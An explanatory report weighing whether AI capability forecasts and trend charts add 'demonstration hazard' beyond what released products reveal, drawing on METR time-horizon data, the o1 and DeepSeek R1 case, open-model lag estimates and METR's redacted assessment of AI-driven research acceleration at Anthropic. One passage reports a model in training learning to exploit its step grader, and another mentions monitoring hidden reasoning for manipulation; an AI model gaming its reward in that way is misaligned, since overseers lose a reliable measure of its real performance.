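# Whether AI forecasts add demonstration hazard when products already reveal capabilities

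## What is demonstration hazard, and how could a forecast carry it?

Demonstration hazard is the risk that comes from others learning that something can be done, even if they don't learn how. The standard example is the atomic bomb. After August 1945 every government knew that a fission weapon worked and that money spent on building one need not be wasted, though the American designs were still secret. In artificial intelligence, developers learn what a system can do from the products and test scores that other companies release. Researchers also publish forecasts and trend charts about systems that nobody has built yet. Some people fear that these forecasts carry a similar hazard, by encouraging a race to build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Others answer that developers can learn as much from the products.

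### Bostrom's vocabulary

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some information is dangerous because of its detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough for a competent team to work out the rest. Under this heading, Bostrom notes that sometimes "the mere demonstration" that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that someone else will manage to copy it. This report calls that effect "demonstration hazard", since Bostrom doesn't name it.

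Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to information that is already public. A would-be attacker must search among countless ways to do damage, so anyone who points out a few especially potent ones shortens the search.

Harm can follow even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom's remarks on military research come closest to the AI case. A country far ahead of its rivals may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, it gains no lasting lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. The harm at issue with AI is similar, in that all developers would reach new capabilities sooner and everyone would have less time to prepare.

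The definition covers only true information, so it fits forecasts awkwardly. A bomb test shows at once that the bomb works, but nobody can check "this will exist by 2029" until 2029. Convergence Analysis' explainer *What are information hazards?* treats a hazard as a risk, which people have to judge before they know the outcome, and which can exist even if the harm never happens or the benefits outweigh it. On that reading, a well-founded forecast can be an information hazard on the day it appears. A badly wrong forecast falls outside the definition, although a company that believes it may spend just as much money in response.

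### Four statements that people run together

Arguments about AI forecasts tend to blur four statements that a rival developer would use quite differently.

- "This exists now." Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported this from tests by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.
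- "This will exist by year Y." In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human 24 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.
- "This route leads there." The forum post *METR Time Horizons* ties the recent pace of progress to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and expects a slowdown once that method takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.
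- "This is worth a great deal." Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, cite the argument that a general AI able to outdo most experts at a month's work would also outdo people at founding startups and writing large applications.

A benchmark, in the table below, is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers compare their models.

| Statement | Released product | Benchmark score | Forecast |
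|---|---|---|---|
| This exists now | Yes, and any buyer can check | Yes, with a number attached | Only as a starting point |
| This will exist by year Y | No | No, though a run of scores suggests a pace | Yes |
| This route leads there | Seldom | Seldom | Often, as the reason for the date |
| This is worth a great deal | Yes, through prices and sales | No | Often, as the reason to care |

A forecast does not demonstrate a capability, but it can still carry demonstration hazard, because a developer who believes "this will exist by 2029" also learns that it can exist. The hazard depends on how strongly developers believe the forecast. If the forecast names a promising route that they had overlooked, it also carries attention hazard.

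In practice, writers move from a measurement to a forecast within a few lines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins with METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, roughly twofold. Two sentences later, it gives a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, may be less than a year away. A hurried reader could easily give this forecast the same weight as the rough measurement before it.

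### Where measurement stops

Trend analysis measures past and present systems and arranges the results by date. Analysts often extend the trend line beyond the latest data point, and only that extension is a forecast. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

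To build the measure, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for graphics chips. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and AI models then attempted the same ones. For each model the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

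$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the probability that model $j$ succeeds at a task that a human completes in time $t$. A higher $\alpha_j$ means a more capable model, and $\beta_j$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$.

These are all measurements, though noisy ones. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The rate of growth is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a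 factor of 2.3.

Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR then plots each horizon against its model's release date, and the points happen to lie close to an exponential curve, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Nothing in the statistical model requires this past trend to continue.

The extrapolation takes a few lines of arithmetic. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long, so reaching it takes between seven and eight doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about four and a half years, until mid-2029, which is also the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues. If the doubling time were half as long, the date would be spring 2027. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, but it excludes a change in the trend and the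 chance that the test tasks misrepresent real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. METR went further in a January 2026 note and called speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught". In one well-known forecasting model, a single poorly measured parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Cotra's guess shows how quickly measurements can overtake a forecast for a specific date. She had put the chance of a time horizon above roughly 40 hours by December at one in five. Within two months, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and she called the forecast much too conservative. By November, METR was reporting a horizon of about one work week.

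At the top of the chart, measurements have become harder to separate from guesses. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is becoming more difficult, and Faisal notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Readers also apply the chart to work it does not cover. It measures neither the jobs that AI could displace nor the odds of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A rival who takes the chart as a demonstration of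 what AI can do in an ordinary office is therefore making an inference, even about the present day.

### The argument that forecasts add little

The case for treating forecasts as nearly harmless runs as follows.

1. Released products reveal to other developers what is achievable.
2. Companies cannot avoid this if they are to sell anything.
3. Forecasts concern the future, and they are weaker evidence than a working system.
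4. So forecasts add little to the hazard that products already create.

The dispute is about added hazard, which is the risk if the forecast is published minus the risk if it isn't, given everything else that is public. The second premise matters because if the products will come out anyway, the risk they create exists with or without the forecast, and the forecaster is responsible only for what the forecast adds.

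The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone, however. It also needs the assumption that a rival would use the forecast to answer a question that some product has answered already. Sometimes that is so. An old prediction that AI would one day do an hour's programming is of no use to a developer who can buy a system that does it. But whether an AI can carry a month-long project through by itself is a question that METR's latest figure of about a week leaves open, and on an open question weak evidence may be the best that anyone has. (It may also be too weak to change anyone's plans, which is a separate matter.)

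In June 2022, Epoch, a new research group that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts advanced AI, introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum with the post *Announcing Epoch*, by Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022). The post described analysing trends and building forecasting models as separate lines of research that inform each other. Two days later, a reader with the username ofer asked how the group decided what to analyse and how to present it. Ofer wrote that such work could be extremely beneficial but could also get people "more hyped about scaling up ML models", that is, about building larger models with more computing power. Ofer pointed out that The Economist had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale", but added that this was not a claim that the article had done net harm.

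Jaime Sevilla, one of Epoch's founders, replied the same day. He wrote that talk of scaling "is unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because "there are already huge incentives". He thought that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such things openly. He still saw some risk, and mentioned two days later that Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article at least three times, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

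Sevilla argued that a forecast adds little motive, whereas the argument about products is that it adds little information. His claim covers only major companies, not smaller firms, governments or investors. It is plausible for major companies, since one that already expects enormous returns is unlikely to double its budget in response to a forecast.

### The case that forecasts point the way

The opposing view starts from the point that incentives affect how much a company spends much more than what it spends the money on. A developer with billions to invest still has to choose among projects, most of which will disappoint. A rival who copies a product already on sale arrives second, but a forecast can describe a capability that nobody has built yet. From the forecast, a rival can learn things that no product reveals: which capability comes next, how soon, and, if the forecaster gives reasons,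 which investments will lead there.

Bostrom's account of attention hazard is the main support for this view. His attacker benefits from a shorter search, and so does a research director with twenty candidate projects. Using only public data is a weak defense for the forecaster, because Bostrom warned against assuming that further discussion of an idea is harmless once the idea is public. A good trend analysis also combines scattered results into a single line that a busy executive can understand at a glance. *METR Time Horizons* puts progress at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and connects the pace to spending on reinforcement learning. A rival could have worked that out alone, but it might have taken longer.

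AI companies do guard information of this general kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions partly support the opposing view, because they are good evidence that a released product leaves out things a rival would want to know. But Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely and withheld the supporting details, which suggests that the company saw more danger in the details than in the overall picture.

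A predicted date alone gives a rival little guidance, but readers also have little reason to believe it. When forecasters explain their reasoning, they give rivals much more guidance.

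## What does a released AI product reveal to other developers?

For the price of a subscription, a developer can try its own problems on a competitor's AI model. The developer learns that a capability exists and can measure its reliability by running the same task a thousand times and counting the failures. A press release or staged demonstration would not show how often the model fails.

A product's price and speed help other developers estimate what it costs to run. Companies seldom sell a service below cost for long, so the price is a rough upper limit on the running cost, unless the company is accepting losses to win customers. Speed is a clue to size, since a bigger model usually takes longer to produce each word on the same chips. Judging by speed, Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters (the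 numbers that training adjusts) than the full models behind them.

A launch also shows what customers will pay for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since May 2025, when it made its programming agent, Claude Code, generally available. Even a rival that doesn't know how Claude Code works can conclude from such a figure that programming agents are worth building.

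A rival can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model to produce similar ones, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text that way. Google has complained that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it works, Fast Company Middle East reports. Distillation goes beyond demonstration hazard because it transfers part of the capability itself. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether distillation or demonstration helped a rival more, because both begin on the day of the launch.

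Companies disclose more in the documents they publish alongside a model. A system card reports on safety tests and often also describes the model's abilities and failures. Benchmark scores save rivals the work of running the comparison themselves. The scores also give rivals a fixed target, since they can tell they are catching up when their own models score similarly on the same test.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1, and what it hid

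On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models such as o1 brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other developers therefore had much to gain from copying o1.

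The announcement contained more than anyone could have learned by using the product. OpenAI outlined its method, large-scale reinforcement learning applied to the chain of reasoning, and published two charts. One showed that accuracy on AIME rose as the model spent more time thinking, and the other that it rose with the amount of computing power used for the reinforcement learning. A patient customer might have guessed the effect of thinking time but could not have discovered the effect of training, because customers only see the finished model. In this report's terms, the training chart was a trend analysis, and it suggested to rivals that spending more on the same method would bring further gains.

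OpenAI also published scores for a stronger model than the one it released. In September, customers could use o1-preview, an early version that solved 45% of the AIME problems. OpenAI reported at the same time that the full model solved 74%, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a learned scoring function ranked the attempts. A rival who relied on the product alone would have underestimated what OpenAI had achieved.

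OpenAI did hide the reasoning itself. Apart from several worked examples in the announcement, users saw only a summary that the model had written. OpenAI explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that programmers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. (The bill did at least reveal roughly how much reasoning the model had done.)

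An experiment DeepSeek published four months later suggests how valuable such text is. Its researchers trained a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it then solved 47% of the AIME problems. When they instead trained the same base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's own reasoning model, mostly worked reasoning, it solved 73%. If OpenAI had shown o1's raw reasoning to every customer, competitors could have tried training their own models on it in the same way.

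### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* mentions that a smaller preview of R1 had come out in November, which shortens the lag to about two months. Alibaba also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. It solved 50% of the AIME problems, slightly more than o1-preview, but scored well below o1-preview on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

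*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits o1 with being the first model to gain from longer chains of reasoning, and says that how to do this effectively was still an open question. DeepSeek's researchers abandoned two approaches that had looked promising in theory. The first was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves in Go. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the model meant to guide the search proved difficult to train.

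What worked was simpler. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a fixed rule checks whether each final answer is correct. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, the training procedure computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less so. Suppose that four answers out of sixteen are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one. With this procedure, and a small extra reward for laying out the answer properly, the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71% without any human examples of reasoning. It also mixed languages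 and was hard to read, and the researchers needed several further stages of training to turn it into R1.

OpenAI had not disclosed how it scored o1's answers during training, or whether it used a search procedure, so DeepSeek still had to find a working method by trial and error. Knowing that some method worked may have given its managers a reason to keep paying for the attempts. DeepSeek probably spent less developing R1 than OpenAI spent developing o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

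OpenAI's published scores also gave DeepSeek information that it could not easily get from the product. By January its target was a later version of o1, which was difficult to test because OpenAI's programming interface was hard to reach from mainland China. The researchers instead took o1's scores from OpenAI's official reports and compared R1's 79.8% on AIME with o1's 79.2%.

### Influence or parallel work?

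OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, and within months several other companies had them, which may be a case of demonstration hazard. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners supposedly found easier to break once one had done it. On this account, a breakthrough persuades other laboratories that they can do it too, and they put a lot of effort into copying it. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

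If the rumor is true, it weakens the case as much as it helps. Two weeks is far too short to build a research program from nothing, so Anthropic must have had most of the components already. Perhaps o1 persuaded it to combine them, or perhaps it was about to do so anyway. Cloutier and colleagues write that by the middle of 2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power when they answer. DeepSeek also had a head start. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in papers from 2023 and 2024, and R1's training procedure came from one of them.

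AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a similar case to o1 but somewhat easier to interpret. It was far more accurate than earlier programs, and DeepMind at first described its design only in general terms. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a program that scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI points out that the team knew the broad architecture but lacked the details, which DeepMind published on the same day the team published its program. Even here, DeepMind had outlined its method as well as demonstrating the result, so nobody can say how far the team would have got knowing only that AlphaFold 2 worked.

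DeepSeek may also have learned from o1's answers. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected this. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by AI. To the extent that such text helped, how quickly DeepSeek developed R1 is not evidence about demonstration.

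o1 probably led DeepSeek to release R1 sooner, since DeepSeek named o1 as the first product of its kind and compared R1 with it test by test. We can't tell how much sooner, because DeepSeek has not published how it divided its researchers and chips among projects before and after September 2024. R1's own influence is easier to trace because DeepSeek released the method along with the model. Scientific American quotes the view that nearly all research on reinforcement learning in language models during 2025 may have drawn on R1.

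### Available is not the same as noticed

Other companies reacted quickly to o1, which had a new capability. ChatGPT set off a bigger reaction, although much of its capability was not new. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, but programmers had had access to a model of the same generation, GPT-3.5, since 15 March (the date in Epoch AI's database of models). For eight and a half months, any company could have paid to test what such a model could do.

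Google reacted with alarm only after ChatGPT launched. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write in their 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, that ChatGPT appears to have increased both the hype around AI and the pace of progress. They make this remark in passing and cite news reports, so it is more a record of what observers thought at the time than a measurement.

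Google probably did not need ChatGPT to learn that a language model could hold a conversation, because it had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. ChatGPT's release showed Google that the public wanted one. ChatGPT was a better product than the underlying model alone, since OpenAI had trained it specifically for dialogue and offered it free in a web browser. But the underlying capability had been on sale since spring 2022, and the companies with the most to lose had not treated it as urgent.

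A product can reveal a capability in principle while the people who could act on it pay little attention, so a forecast or chart could still create attention hazard. But few charts would persuade executives as much as trying ChatGPT themselves and watching their customers and children use it.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The replication lag is the time between one developer demonstrating a capability and another matching it. Outsiders can estimate it most easily for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, by comparing them with the closed models that companies offer only as a service.

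In May 2026, Epoch AI published a general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To test significance, the analysts resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

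Even six months may underestimate the lag, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. For computer security, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from a range of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest figure, six to seven months for October 2026, which also covers only security.

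Analysts disagree about whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and find that open models match the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The forum post finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Part of the disagreement comes from how each analysis decides that an open model has caught up. The post counts 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1, because R1 passed several of the same score thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues get 8.5 months because they count until May 2025, when an updated R1 reached o1's level on their combined score. A halving trend based on three eras is weak evidence. The private benchmarks are probably the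 better guide to how far behind open models are, because they are harder to train for.

None of these numbers measures the effect of demonstration. Let $L$ be the observed lag between the leader's launch and the rival's, and let $T$ be what the lag would have been if the rival had learned nothing from the leader. The leader's launch then saved the rival $T - L$. If DeepSeek would have finished R1 within six months of o1's launch anyway, learning from OpenAI saved it less than two months. If it would have taken two years, the saving was nearly twenty months. The observed lag is the same in both cases, so we can't calculate the saving without knowing $T$, which nobody has observed.

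Even if someone found out $T$, the saving would still include what the rival got from distilled answers, published papers, gossip and new hires, as well as from knowing that the capability was possible. The speed of catching up therefore sets only an upper bound on how much demonstration contributes. A short lag may even suggest that it contributed little. Epoch AI says that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A company that catches up in four months has had hardly any time for research since the release, so it had probably done much of the research beforehand.

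### Can companies avoid revealing what they have?

The lags above are measured from the release date, which companies choose. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. During those seven months, competitors could not learn anything from the product.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid demonstrating its capabilities to other developers. In a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them, even where it published no method. It gave up a possible early lead by waiting to offer Claude to customers until the gap between Claude and the models already on the market had narrowed.

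But the benefit was small, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the end of the year. A company that holds back a product delays the demonstration only until another company makes it, and only the company that waited loses sales. The revenue that came with Claude Code suggests that these losses have grown since 2022. Wasil and colleagues add that publishing results and releasing models help a laboratory attract investors and talented researchers, so a company that does neither may also find it harder to raise money and hire.

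A company can take less drastic steps than delaying a release. It can release weaker versions first, admit only selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, or degrade what it sells, as OpenAI did when it replaced o1's reasoning with a summary. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages for users and tried to compensate by training the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers. Epoch AI expects that restricting the strongest models to a few customers would make distillation much harder for companies with little computing power. It would do less to hide that the capability exists, because customers talk and companies usually want the publicity.

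The claim that companies unavoidably reveal what is achievable therefore covers fewer facts than it seems to. A company that sells a capability to the public cannot conceal that the capability exists, roughly what it costs or whether people want it. The company still decides when to launch and how much of the reasoning, the training curves and the best scores to disclose. Before the launch, competitors can only guess, so a forecast published in the seven months between GPT-4's training and its release would not have repeated anything they could check for themselves.

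## What do released products leave hidden?

A company's staff have usually worked with a model for some time before it goes on sale, and by then they may already have a better one. Some models are never sold. METR warned about this gap between internal and public models in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, arguing that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks. Competitors can test only the models they can buy, and METR's charts have a similar limit because the latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models.

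Someone who only queries a finished model also can't tell which methods its makers tried and dropped, or how close they came to dropping the one that worked. DeepSeek's researchers described two approaches that had failed, which may have saved their readers months of wasted work.

Some abilities stay hidden even in a product that anyone can buy, because drawing them out takes too much computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, and so get more out of the same model. OpenAI's o1, an early example, did much better on the AIME exam when OpenAI gave it many attempts at each problem. A rival with a large budget could discover such abilities by experiment, so in principle the product does reveal them. But the rival has to think of trying, and even the company that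 built the model may not have thought of it.

A product doesn't reveal its maker's plans. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so customers would not have noticed these changes. A competitor could take the news as a chance to catch up, or as a reason to worry less about falling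 behind.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important thing a company's products hide is probably how fast it is progressing internally. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

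METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to. The records it received included the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out as useful. With those dates, METR could put the models Anthropic sold and the ones it never sold on the same timeline.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

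Brinsa explains that this interval allows only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The team did not all agree on the overall conclusion, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

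METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews show why this could only be a guess. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

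People who followed only the released products would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. Epoch AI also found signs of acceleration in public results but could not determine a precise growth rate.

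### The conclusion and the evidence for it

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published, and it cut most of the supporting evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to list what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's published finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is not public.

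The company therefore released the statement "our research is going about twice as fast, mostly because of AI" and treated the reasons behind it as the hazard. This makes sense if a rival gains more from the reasons than from the statement itself. A developer that wants the same speed-up can't use the overall rate to decide what to invest in. It should buy chips if the limit is computing power for experiments, or use more AI agents if the limit is how quickly people can write and check code.

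The headline does contain some information, however. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out from the public conclusion how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute, $C$, and a multiplier, $A$, that reflects better algorithms. Their growth rates, $g_C$ and $g_A$, then add up to the growth rate of capability. If capability grows twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, the growth of $A$ must rise by a factor of

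$$\frac{2(g_A + g_C) - g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

This factor is 3 if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, since ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about twelve times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and two numbers this rough could be close by chance.

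A rival that accepts this arithmetic learns that AI research assistants may be worth far more than the published doubling suggests, which is a reason to invest in them. Anthropic's disclosures would already have given it much of that reason. Mowshowitz notes that the company's system cards had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times for a Haiku model. Cotra adds that Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 was only slightly higher, so it mainly added an outsider's confirmation and a judgment about the cause. That still led some forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

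Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the redactions more for safety or for profit, because the same deletions serve both. The company has given both reasons. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, called the details commercially sensitive and said they could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

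In Britain, the House of Commons business committee tried to get the missing evidence. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted assessment. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

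Byrne's distinction matters for judging the hazard because the redacted details can speed up rivals only if rivals see them. A confidential copy would therefore add little risk unless it leaked, and Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk when it showed METR the evidence.

### What the public version of the risk report left out

METR published a second document on 5 November, about Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. METR read both the public and private versions of the report. Brinsa writes that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's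 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for oversight but would not help any competitor. Anthropic's scaling policy, as Cotra summarises it, defines dramatic acceleration as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic could have written "about two", which would have told the public more and added almost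 no demonstration hazard.

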